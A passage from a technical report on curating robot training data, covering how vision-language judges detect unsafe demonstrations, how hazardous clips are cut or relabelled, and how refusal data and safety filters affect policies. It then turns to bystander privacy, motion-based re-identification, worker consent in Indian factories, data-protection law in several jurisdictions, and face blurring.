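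Most of these checks don't work on egocentric video, which has no force data and often no reliable measure of distance to bystanders. A developer can convert the hand movements into motions for the target robot and test them in simulation for speed and collisions, but only if the surroundings are known well enough to reconstruct.

### Using a vision-language model as a judge

Semantic hazards, and the physical ones that telemetry misses, call for a vision-language model. A workable procedure is:

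1. Run the telemetry checks and note the time of each alert.
2. Give the model the instruction or caption, with closely spaced frames around any alert and evenly spaced frames from the rest of the recording.
3. Ask what could go wrong if the robot copied the action, which object or person would be harmed, and when the danger begins.
4. Tell it that a failed task isn't necessarily dangerous and a successful one isn't necessarily safe, as Kim and colleagues do in their prompt.
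5. Send everything it flags to a person, together with a random sample of what it passes.

Two groups have measured how often such judges are wrong. Kim and colleagues used 249 of their policy recordings, 83 of them unsafe. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai built a set of 5,000 simulated trajectories, 88.6% of which contain a safety violation. They drew 500 observations from it, half of them violations, and asked eleven models whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The counts in the table are calculated from the F1 scores and accuracies that Kim and colleagues published.

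| Judge | Test | Unsafe cases found | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Kim and colleagues | 43 of 83 (52%) | 28 of 166 (17%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Kim and colleagues | 0 of 83 | 0 of 166 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | Kim and colleagues | 42 of 83 (51%) | 22 of 166 (13%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Tabbara and colleagues | 56.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tabbara and colleagues | 52.8% | 8.8% |
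| RoboBrain2.0-32B | Tabbara and colleagues | 85.6% | 64.4% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | Tabbara and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

The better judges miss nearly half of the unsafe cases, and two models in the table never flagged anything. Newer and larger models may well do better. But the *SafeCasa* test was easier than real curation in one respect, because for unsafe recordings the judge received frames centred on the moment the danger began. Telemetry alerts can identify that moment in some recordings, but not for semantic hazards.

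Fine-tuning had different effects on the two judges that Kim and colleagues trained. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged nothing before fine-tuning, and afterwards it produced both correct detections and false alarms. They also tested the other judge, a small open model called LLaVA-v1.5, on 140 recordings made by human operators or by deliberately damaging good demonstrations. It found 38 of the 64 unsafe ones both before and after fine-tuning, while its false alarms fell from 24 to none. On the policy's own recordings, the fine-tuned version still raised 29 false alarms. It may have learned to recognise the artificial damage, which the policy recordings don't contain.

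Even a modest false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work when unsafe clips are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 clips are unsafe. A judge with the error rates of the fine-tuned Qwen model would find 51 of the 100 unsafe clips and wrongly flag about 1,300 safe ones, so a reviewer would see roughly 26 false alarms for each unsafe clip. At the same rates, it would flag about 1,360 of the 10,000 hours in RoboCap-10k. One person working full time could watch that in eight months, which a company can afford, but the judge would have missed about half of the unsafe footage.

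### Human review, and the lack of audits

Human judgement isn't perfectly reliable either. Kim and colleagues set aside 80 of their initial 600 recordings because the reviewers were unsure of the label or saw more than one kind of danger. The two reviewers labelled different tasks, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. A review process should include an "unclear" option, and two people should label some of the same clips.

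The sample of clips that the judge passed gives an estimate of what it missed. If a reviewer watches $n$ of them and finds no danger, the true share $p$ is probably below the value at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 safe clips, the share could still be 0.1%, or more than a thousand episodes in a corpus the size of RoboCap-10k.

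No published audit appears to give the share of unsafe demonstrations in a public robot dataset. None of the filters that Liang and colleagues list for their 2.5 million episodes screens for safety. Li and colleagues warn that demonstrations often come from unvetted sources, but they are concerned with deliberate poisoning rather than accidents. The 16% of recordings in *SafeCasa* that are unsafe show a policy's behaviour, not a human operator's. That policy was trained on RoboCasa-365, whose human demonstrations Kim and colleagues consider safe. If they are right, many of the drops and collisions were the policy's own errors, and filtering the human demonstrations would not have prevented them.

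### Deleting, cutting or labelling

Once a reviewer has confirmed a hazard, there are four things a developer can do with the recording:

| Treatment | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the demonstration | Danger throughout, with nothing useful to learn | Loses the surrounding skill and the rare scene |
| Cut out the segment | A short error in otherwise good work | Can remove the recovery |
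| Keep it and label it as bad | Hazards that the robot should recognise and avoid | The policy may learn the wrong cue |
| Use it only in a safety model | Collisions, drops and clear violations | Needs precise labels and a second model |

Deleting a recording prevents the policy from learning the dangerous action from it, but any unsafe recordings the judge misses stay in the data. In the bench-saw example, 2 of 100 workers reached across the spinning blade. If the judge finds only one of them, 1 of the remaining 99 still shows the dangerous reach. Deletion can also remove safe examples that the policy could have learned from. Removing every clip with a knife in it leaves no examples of careful knife work, and removing every clip with a person close by leaves no examples of keeping clear of people.

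Cutting preserves more of the recording, but it matters where the cut is made. Suppose a mug begins to slip at 6.0 s, the operator catches it at 6.4 s and has it steady again by 8 s. Removing everything from 5.5 to 8 s also removes the catch, which may be one of very few examples of what to do when a mug slips. The policy will make its own mistakes on a real robot, and without such examples its training data won't cover the situations that follow. It is better to exclude only the actions that led to the slip and keep the recovery, as long as the recovery is itself safe, which grabbing a falling knife would not be.

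When making the cut, the developer also has to account for policies that predict several actions at once. If a policy predicts 16 actions at 15 per second, a training example that starts a second before the cut still contains actions from inside it. The developer has to give those actions a weight of 0 or drop the examples that overlap the cut. If the model also predicts future images, the images from the dangerous segment need the same treatment.

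Labelling keeps the dangerous scene but changes what the policy learns from it. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*, give the nearest evidence on how well this works. They took ordinary images from DROID, used an image editor to add hazards such as a knife beside a hand or a pot full of oil, and generated videos of a robot causing harm. They combined 6,000 of these clips with 6,000 safe DROID demonstrations and fine-tuned WoG, a model that predicts features of the future to help it choose actions. For each unsafe clip, they replaced the action label with "do nothing". They also added a loss on the predicted future:

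$$L_{\text{rep}}=\begin{cases}1-\cos(O,f) & \text{for a safe clip}\\ \max\big(0,\ \cos(O,f)-0.2\big) & \text{for an unsafe clip}\end{cases}$$

Here $O$ describes what happens next in the video and $f$ is the model's prediction. Training moves the prediction closer to the actual future in safe clips and further from the harmful future in unsafe ones.

On 1,200 new hazardous scenes, the share in which the model produced an unsafe action fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. The final rate was lowest for knives near hands (0.5%) and highest for objects that might fall (18.0%). Success at ordinary tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1% on one standard test and from 46.9% to 43.8% on another. But Yin and colleagues count almost any movement as unsafe, including backing away from the hand, so the 98.92% mostly means that the original model moved. The unsafe clips are also artificial while the safe ones are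 real, so the model may partly have learned to recognise edited images.

An idle filter like the one for DROID would delete examples labelled "do nothing", so the developer should run that filter before adding them. Stopping is also not always safe. A robot holding a pan of burning oil needs to put it down, and a humanoid that stops controlling its balance falls over.

### Data for a separate safety model

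A safety model checks the policy's actions while the robot is working, so it needs examples of dangerous behaviour that the policy itself should never imitate. *WAtcher* (2026) creates these examples on a real robot arm by altering short pieces of good demonstrations and running them. The pipeline labels each piece by what happened, because an alteration meant to cause a collision sometimes causes none. A person then checks every label and marks the dangerous interval in the video. Ten trajectories produced 258 labelled pieces, which the developers used to adapt their safety model to that arm.

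The 5,000 trajectories that Tabbara and colleagues plan to release are in principle also this kind of data, but they used the set to test judges, not to train their own safety filter. They had hoped that a vision-language model could label failure states for the filter, but after seeing its error rates they computed failures from exact positions in the simulator. The filter then had to choose safe actions from camera images and a written constraint such as "avoid the milk box". On a task in which the robot carried a block past obstacles, collisions fell from 76% to 46% of trials, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. When the robot wiped a table, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt it removed fell from 62% to 6%. So even with good data for a safety model, it isn't safe to relax the filtering of the policy's own data.

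### HazardArena's paired tasks

Deleting every unsafe demonstration may not be enough to produce a safe policy, even though it leaves the policy nothing dangerous to copy. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for semantic hazards, using 51 simulated scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical hazards. Each scenario has a safe and an unsafe version with the same layout and required movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one.

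The twins help distinguish a policy that avoids danger from one that lacks skill. A policy that fails to put a power bank on a stove may have detected the danger, or it may lack the skill to place the object. If it can put the power bank on the tray, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0) on ten safe tasks with 100 demonstrations each. The training data contained no unsafe instructions or dangerous episodes. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the unsafe counterparts. By the end of training, π0 averaged 36% success on the safe tasks and 33% on the unsafe ones, and VLA-Adapter averaged 25% and 22%.

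Success rates understate the danger, because a robot can carry out most of a harmful action and then drop the object. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot engaged with the task (came within 10 cm of the relevant object) and whether it committed (reached a position from which the harm was imminent). On the unsafe tasks, π0 committed 61% of the time, almost twice its success rate. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, NORA would look safer than VLA-Adapter by success rate alone (34% against 36%), but it committed much more often (62% against 46%).

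The same thing happened on a real robot. Chen and colleagues ran π0 on a Franka Panda arm with 100 trials per instruction, using a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless substitutes for hazards. After training on safe demonstrations only, the model succeeded in 46.0% of safe tasks and completed 39.6% of unsafe ones.

| Task | Safe success | Unsafe completion | Safe success with refusals | Unsafe completion with refusals |
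|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The models could have behaved this way without recognizing the danger. A policy that ignored the changed word in the instruction and repeated the closest movement it had learned would behave in much the same way. In either case, training without dangerous examples didn't teach the models when to stop.

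### Adding refusals or an external judge

The last two columns of the table come from a second version of π0, which also learned from refusal demonstrations. Software generated these from the unsafe twins. In each one, the simulated robot begins the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its starting position without taking the harmful step. Chen and colleagues mixed refusals and safe demonstrations in equal numbers.

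In simulation, training on refusals cut π0's success on unsafe tasks from 33% to 4% and its commitment rate from 61% to 6%, with no loss on the safe tasks. VLA-Adapter's commitment rate fell from 44% to 3%. The remaining failures occurred mostly where the safe and unsafe versions of a task looked or sounded alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The baby task caused no failures on the real arm, so the weakness may depend on the particular objects. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned superficial signs of danger, such as a visible outlet. The refusals and the tests came from the same generator, so the benefit may not carry over to hazards missing from the refusal data.

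The other remedy left the policy unchanged and added a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to monitor it. The model checked the scene and the instruction at the start of a task and then about every 20 steps, and held the arm still if it predicted harm. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of personal hazards, 75% of food hazards and 73% of chemical hazards. But it detected no property hazards, so it would have let the robot throw away a wallet or a ring. It also wrongly stopped 33% of the safe tasks in the fire category and 22% in the personal category.

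The judge relied heavily on the instruction. It found 83% of hazards with images and text, 92% with text alone and only 24% with images alone, although text alone also raised its false alarms from 14% to 25%. Much human video comes without an instruction, so it needs a caption before a judge looks for hazards. The caption has to include the details that make the action unsafe, such as the fact that the item being put in the bin is a wallet.

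### What fine-tuning results imply for pre-training

HazardArena tested fine-tuning with 1,000 safe demonstrations on models that already had general skills. It didn't compare a model pre-trained on filtered data with one pre-trained on all the data. The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that safe demonstrations alone don't enable a policy to refuse a harmful version of the same movement.

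The same weakness probably applies to pre-training by behaviour cloning, because it uses the same kind of loss. A model that has learned to put many objects on many surfaces will have the skill to put a power bank on a stove, even if no demonstration in the corpus shows this. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on actions may suppress safety knowledge that the underlying vision-language model already has. Pre-training may differ in this respect, because a large and varied corpus might preserve more of that knowledge than ten narrow tasks do, or overwrite more of it.

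The experiment also does not show that filtering is useless. It had no unsafe demonstrations to remove, so it did not measure how much harm they cause when they stay in. If a corpus contains clips of people reaching across moving blades, deleting them removes a direct source of that behaviour. Deletion makes most sense for dangerous motion, while semantic hazards also call for examples of refusing, waiting or choosing a safer action. Refusals generated in simulation can provide some of these examples without anyone staging real danger.

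### Training policies to work with a safety filter

Many robots will also have a run-time safety filter, which changes the policy's action when it would lead to a collision. One common design measures the distance $h$ between the robot and an obstacle and requires

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha=2$ per second, the hand may approach at up to 20 cm/s from 10 cm away, but only at 4 cm/s from 2 cm away. The distance can never fall faster than $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which doesn't reach zero, so in theory the hand never touches the obstacle. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the policy wanted.

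The filter can push the arm to places that the training data never covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) studied this by placing an obstacle directly in the arm's way as it put a sponge in a basket or closed a drawer. Each policy trained on 50 direct demonstrations of a task plus 150 others, which were either additional direct demonstrations, varied paths without a blocking obstacle, or paths around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

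| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around an obstacle | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

None of the direct demonstrations included a collision, and their obstacles were in view but never in the way. Without a filter, policies trained on them hit the obstacle in every trial. As in HazardArena, but here in physical trials, safe examples that never required avoiding a danger didn't teach the policy to avoid it. The filter prevented the collisions, but these policies then often failed to finish.

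The policy trained on varied demonstrations still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the π0.5 policy trained on varied sponge paths avoided a familiar obstacle in 80% of trials and unfamiliar ones in 50%. The policy trained on paths around an obstacle did so in 65% and 35% of trials, respectively. The filter modelled only the end of the arm and the obstacle, so it couldn't have prevented the elbow from hitting something.

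The benefit of variety also carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 sponge demonstrations with detours and 100 direct drawer demonstrations closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials with the filter on, compared with 5% for a policy trained only on direct demonstrations. If the same holds at a larger scale, detours anywhere in a pre-training corpus could help a policy recover after a filter intervenes. The study used clean detours rather than near-misses, so it supports keeping recoveries only indirectly. However, curating too strictly could remove useful demonstrations, since a score that rewards short or uniform motion would rank these detours among the worst in the set.

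## Whose data is in the recordings, and what consent and law require

A demonstration can be accurate, well executed and safe, and still show people who never agreed to appear in it. Quality and safety checks don't detect missing consent, and the footage often looks the same with or without it.

### Who is in the recordings

In Bengaluru, the staffing company Instawork pays market vendors to wear head-mounted cameras while they work. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, describes a grocer whose camera also films customers handing over money at the counter, though they came only to buy groceries. The same problem arises in homes. *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) describes an open-source stereo camera and 1,462 sessions recorded with it. The owner of every space gave permission, yet household members and visitors still appear in the footage.

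| Person | How they get into the data | What can identify them |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer | Films their own work | Hands, tattoos, voice, reflections, head and hand motion, account code |
| Teleoperator | Drives the robot | Motion of the headset and controllers, voice, account code |
| Co-workers | Work nearby | Face, body, voice, name badges |
| Customers | Come to the counter | Face, voice, bank cards, documents |
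| Household members and visitors | Live in or visit the home | Face, voice, letters, screens, the home itself |
| Children | Are present at home or in a shop | Face, voice, school uniform |
| Passers-by | Walk past | Face, body, number plates |

Several of these identifiers remain after a publisher removes the obvious ones. Reka, an AI company, removes GPS coordinates, device identifiers and capture times from RekaDaily-10k, its published dataset of 7,834 hours of daily-life video. But the room shown in a clip can still reveal where someone filmed it. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a fine-tuned model rank clips by their similarity to a given first-person clip. The top result came from the same place in 89% of cases.

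Reka and *Ego-OSCAR* both pseudonymise contributors by replacing each name with a salted hash, a code computed from the name or account and a secret string. Videos with the same code come from the same contributor, so anyone who recognises the person in one video can find the rest. The code is still worth keeping internally, because the company needs it to find a contributor's videos if that person withdraws.

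### Recognising people by how they move

Motion is the least obvious identifier in the table. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players slice flying blocks. The headset and two hand controllers each report a position and an orientation, which makes 18 numbers per sample. They trained a classifier on five minutes of motion per player and tested it on separate sessions. It picked the right player out of all 55,541 in 94.33% of cases when given 100 seconds of motion, and in 73.20% when given 10 seconds.

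An earlier study identified individuals in a group of 511 users with 95% accuracy, but in a group that small, fixed measurements such as height can be enough to tell people apart. With 55,541 candidates, many people have the same height, so the classifier also has to use differences in how they move.

First-person video reveals some of this motion even without a motion sensor, because the picture shifts when the head moves. Hoshen and Peleg (2014), in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, recognised wearers from the camera motion in a few seconds of walking footage. Li and colleagues instead compared whole videos, testing whether the top match for a first-person clip involved the same wearer. They searched first among other first-person clips and then among footage from external cameras.

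| Study | Data | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | 100 seconds of head and hand motion | 94.33% | 0.0018% |
| Nair and colleagues | 10 seconds of head and hand motion | 73.20% | 0.0018% |
| Hoshen and Peleg | A few seconds of walking video | Over 90% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues | First-person clip to first-person clip | 81.25% | 0.57% |
| Li and colleagues | First-person clip to outside camera | 50.31% | 0.57% |

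The chance column matters because accuracy depends on the number of candidates. In *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion privacy, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) note that 50% accuracy is no better than guessing with two candidates but extraordinary with 55,000. They found that half of the proposed defences had been tested on about 60 people or fewer, so a defence may seem to work only because its test was easy.

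Part of EgoPrivacy's 81% result may come from matching the room rather than the person, since people often film several clips in one place. The result also requires a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Without fine-tuning, the best model got 4.85%, although the paper's abstract lists identity among the attributes that such models recover with 70–80% accuracy. A model without fine-tuning guessed the wearer's gender correctly 73% of the time, compared with 61% for always naming the more common one. For age group, it did no better than always naming the most common group.

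Published robot training corpora contain the same kind of motion data. RoboCap-10k includes the position of the head and 21 points on each hand, recorded 30 times a second. *HubEgo-100K* includes head acceleration and rotation at about 100 samples a second. *Xperience-10M*, a 10,000-hour corpus from the company Ropedia, adds audio and full-body motion. A teleoperator who wears a headset produces almost exactly the data that Nair and colleagues used, even if no camera films the operator.

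To identify the person in a track, an attacker also needs a labelled sample of that person's motion, perhaps from a game account. Accuracy may well be lower across activities, because sewing differs from slicing blocks. Linking two recordings of one anonymous worker is easier, because the task and equipment are the same. The median RoboCap-10k episode lasts 17.8 seconds, but wearers record during shifts of 6 to 12 hours, so an attacker who links a few episodes has more than 100 seconds of motion.

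Removing the tracks from a release would help only partly if the video stays in, because anyone can estimate the motion again from the video. Ibragimov and colleagues also note that an attacker can often use the same method to infer gender or health from motion by training it on different labels. When the data is public, there may be no way to find out who carried out such an attack. The terms for *Xperience-10M* prohibit re-identification, and users must sign an agreement before getting access, so the company has someone to hold responsible, although the data is still not anonymous.

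### Consent when an employer hands out the camera

In October 2026, NPR reported that a factory worker in Karur, a textile centre in southern India, said nobody had told her the purpose of the camera she was wearing. AFP journalists had seen eight people at a Karur textile factory wearing head cameras and smart glasses from the data company Objectways, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*. Ravi Shankar, the head of Objectways, told the journalists that robots are supposed to take over some jobs so that people can do better ones.

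Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* gives a more detailed account of a garment factory in Gurugram, near Delhi. In April 2026, two strangers handed out cameras for the workers to wear from 10 am to 4 pm for a week. The workers heard that the company wanted to know what they did during their shifts. They told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, either verbally or in writing. The cameras came from Egolab, which sells such footage for robot training and belongs to Build AI, the company behind *Egocentric-100K*. That dataset appeared in December 2025, so it can't contain these recordings. Egolab's head of business operations said the company had obtained consent "in our own way" and didn't elaborate.

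Egolab's documents describe the wearers as volunteers who would feel valued for contributing to AI. In the same documents, Egolab offers factory owners an efficiency report in exchange for access to their workers. A sample report compares the "best worker" with the "worst worker" and counts the time the wearer of one numbered camera spent socialising. So even a worker who understood that the footage would train robots might have had reason to worry about it. One worker said they couldn't talk to their spouse with the device on, and sometimes switched it off.

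Other reports describe similar arrangements. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation of factories that received payment while many workers weren't fully informed. Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026) quotes India's oldest trade union as saying that using workers to build automation tools adds to existing exploitation.

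As described, the procedure for RoboCap-10k is much better. Besides collecting the wearers' consent forms, the developers had every employer sign a data agreement before recording began. Hughes and colleagues say that participation was voluntary, that wearers were paid on top of their wages, and that nobody used the footage to judge anyone's performance. They recorded no audio. But they leave compliance with labour and privacy law to the partner in each country, who also has a business relationship with the employer.

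RekaDaily-10k relies on paid contractors who opt in. Reka tells them to record only if the other adults present agree, and otherwise to keep people out of the frame. Anyone who finds something that shouldn't be in the collection can email the company, which promises to remove it. This helps people who know about a particular video, but someone who only suspects they were filmed would have to search 397,171 videos, which would take almost eleven months to watch without a break. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the collection, counted 256,819 downloads in one month. That isn't a count of users, but it does mean there are many copies from which Reka can't remove a video.

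A signature is weak evidence of consent if refusing could cost someone their job. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example without that pressure in its 2020 guidelines on consent. A film crew wants to film part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there, and anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming, with no penalty. On a sewing line, a worker who refuses would similarly keep the same kind of machine, the same shift and the same base pay. It also helps if someone other than the supervisor asks.

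A developer can test whether consent was voluntary by counting refusals. If a supplier asked 300 workers at one factory and all 300 agreed, the developer should find out why nobody refused, since at least a few people usually dislike wearing a camera for six hours. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of people interacting with robots, had a formal review that covered coercion among other risks. *HumanCOIN* (2026), a 12,500-hour corpus, lets participants withdraw at any time without penalty.

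In theory, gig workers can turn down a job more easily. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports on Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves and says its customers include three leading AI labs. But the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in argues in *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* that people may accept recording to keep their access to work. It discusses the home-services company Pronto, where customers can reportedly opt out but it is unclear whether workers can.

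### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. To decide whether someone can be identified, a company must consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and technology. An image of a visible face is clearly personal data. A long hand track probably is too, given the results for virtual reality, at least if it comes with a contributor code.

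Coded data remains personal data for a company that holds the key. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The ruling could help a developer who buys coded tracks under contract, but it helps much less with a public release, because the recipients include people who hold other data about the same workers.

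Biometric data is defined more narrowly, as data that results from specific technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The strictest rules apply when the purpose is to identify someone, so they cover face recognition but probably not ordinary video or hand tracks that serve only as action labels. *HUI360* (2026), a dataset recorded by a robot in a public building, used face recognition to find and remove people who had withdrawn, with the matches checked by hand. This is an effective way to honour a withdrawal, but the software also has to scan everyone else's face.

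A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and two are realistic here. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. The other is legitimate interests, for which the company must show that its aim is lawful, that it needs the data to achieve that aim, and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. Children's interests weigh particularly heavily. If blurred video trains the model just as well, the company can hardly argue that it needs visible faces.

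For bystanders, legitimate interests is usually the only practical legal ground, because nobody can collect a consent form from every customer in a shop. The company still has to inform them. In a December 2025 case about body cameras worn by Stockholm ticket inspectors, the Court of Justice ruled that people must get certain information at the moment of recording. A sign can give the main points. The *HUI360* team put posters beside the robot and emailed everyone who worked in the building about the recording and their right to withdraw their data.

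Someone who withdraws consent can have their data erased if the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. A person recorded on the basis of legitimate interests can object, and the company must then erase the data unless it has an overriding reason to keep using it. If the company has published the data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it about the request. Controlled access makes this easier, because a company with signed agreements knows whom to tell. Scientific research is exempt if erasure would seriously impair it, but a company building a commercial robot may not qualify.

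A trained model can contain personal data. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of getting the data by accident through a query, is insignificant. A VLA that outputs only arm movements has few ways to reveal a face. A world-action model such as GR00T 2 predicts camera images, so a developer should give it frames from the training set and check whether real faces or documents appear in the predictions. If a company trained its model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator may order it to delete the data and even the model.

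In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. Under the proposal, whether data is personal would depend on who receives it, and the law would confirm that AI development can rely on legitimate interests. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so a developer should check the current wording before relying on either change.

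### India, China and Illinois

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital data about any identifiable individual and has no separate category for biometrics. It requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unconditional, and requires a parent's verifiable consent for anyone under 18. An employer may process some data for employment purposes without consent, but selling footage to a robot company is hard to justify as an employment purpose.

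The Act is coming into force in stages. NeGD (2026), an Indian government agency for digital services, announced that the rules for registering consent managers took effect on 13 November 2026. These are companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. The implementing rules of November 2025 delayed most of the duties on companies until May 2027. Suraksha P (2026) reported in *NHRC member defends notice to MeitY* that an industry association cited such delays when it called an intervention by the human rights commission premature. A corpus recorded now will probably still be in use when the duties begin.

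Astha Kapoor, co-director of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, told Scroll that personal data law doesn't cover this kind of data, because nobody can readily tell whose hand is making a garment. She would prefer collective rights for workers. Her point about identification is plausible for a closely cropped clip of two hands, but not for the Gurugram recordings, because the visitors wrote down each camera's serial number beside the worker's factory ID. Whoever holds that list can identify every wearer. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) records that, before the main legal duties start, India's IT ministry opened an investigation into Human Archive, the company behind the HA-Ego-1K dataset, over consent and privacy.

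China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, does not recognize legitimate interests as a general ground for processing personal data. An employer can process the data it needs to manage staff under lawful workplace rules, but robot training will usually need consent. Biometric data, location tracking and all data about children under 14 count as sensitive. A company that relies on consent must get separate consents for sensitive data and for sending data abroad, so one signature on a general employment contract is not enough. Images from equipment installed in a public place may be used only for public security unless people consent separately. It is unclear whether a camera on a worker's head counts as installed.

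Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is narrower but carries more financial risk. It covers scans of hand or face geometry, along with fingerprints, voiceprints and eye scans. A company must state in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. Unlike the EDPB, the Illinois legislature accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment. But even with a release, a company may not sell or otherwise profit from a biometric identifier. Victims can sue for $1,000 each if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

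The Act excludes photographs, but courts have applied it to face measurements that software computes from them. *Xperience-10M* includes numbers describing the shape of each wearer's hands, which a court could treat as hand geometry. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone. A company selling hand-shape data from Illinois would therefore have to argue that the data can't identify the people measured.

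### Admitting a recording to the corpus

The strictest of these rules make a reasonable common standard, because a corpus usually mixes countries and the developer can't easily retrain a model for each one. A recording should meet all of the following conditions before anyone copies it into the training data:

| Condition | Evidence to store | Grounds for holding it back |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | The notice, in the wearer's language, naming robot training and any sale or publication | The wearer heard another reason, such as a productivity study |
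| Consent traceable | A signed form linked to the recording by a code, and the number of people who refused | No form, or a penalty for refusing |
| Bystanders handled | Photographs of signs, the instructions to wearers and the legal ground | Identifiable bystanders with no notice or no legal ground |
| Sensitive places excluded | A list of banned places and a log of pauses | Toilets, changing rooms, clinics, places of worship or schools |
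| Audio dropped unless needed | The recorder's settings, or a written reason for keeping sound | Conversations that the task doesn't require |
| Withdrawal possible | A working contact and a tested way to find every copy | Nobody can match a person to their recordings |

A request for consent has to state a specific purpose. A seamstress who reads only "improving technology" won't know that a company may use the video to train a robot to sew, or that strangers will be able to download it. A developer that collected a corpus for internal use has to ask again before publishing it.

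Sensitive places are easiest to avoid during recording. A wearer should be able to pause the camera with one button, without giving a reason or losing pay. When sensitive material is recorded anyway, *HubEgo-100K* uses software to find children, other people's faces and private text, and cuts out the surrounding footage. Some of this material can be blurred instead, but blurring misses some faces and can hide the hands.

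Most policies take no sound as input, so it is better to switch off the microphone than to delete the audio track later. Sound can occasionally be useful, for example to detect when a drill breaks through a board. A contact microphone on the tool would then record the drill and pick up much less of any nearby conversation.

The form should also say what withdrawal can and can't achieve. A company can promise to delete its own copies by a stated date and leave the recordings out of future training runs. It can't promise to retrieve a public dataset from everyone who downloaded it, and it shouldn't suggest that deleting a file changes a model already trained on it. To keep its promise, the company must be able to find every copy and clip that a withdrawal request covers.

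Developers who buy data should check the consent forms themselves. They can pick 60 wearers at random, ask the supplier for their forms and have someone independent call a few of the wearers. If all 60 forms are in order, the share of missing or faulty ones is probably below 5%, by the same rule of three that applies to unsafe clips. The calls matter more than the forms, since a supplier can produce a signature from a worker who was never told what the camera was for. Recordings that fail these checks should stay in separate storage for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the supplier looks for the missing evidence. If the supplier finds none, the developer should delete the recordings.

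## Hiding people in the footage without spoiling the training signal

A recording that passes the consent and legal checks can still show customers, co-workers and visitors. The usual remedy is to blur their faces, but people are often recognisable without a face, and a misplaced blur can cover the hands that the model is supposed to learn from. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Detect the faces in every frame from every camera.
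2. Link the detections of each face into a track.
3. Fill in the frames where the detector missed the face.
4. Enlarge each box slightly.
5. Blur the face, or replace it.
6. Re-encode the video from the altered frames.
7. Destroy the original or lock it away.

### Detecting faces

Most face detectors are trained on photographs taken at eye level. A camera on a hat captures faces from above, at the distorted edge of a fisheye image, behind tools or blurred by head movement. Hughes and colleagues therefore trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of RoboCap footage in which people had marked the faces. They compared it with RetinaFace, a standard detector, on 1,336 faces from sessions held out of training. The table gives precision in one row and recall in the others, at two detection thresholds.

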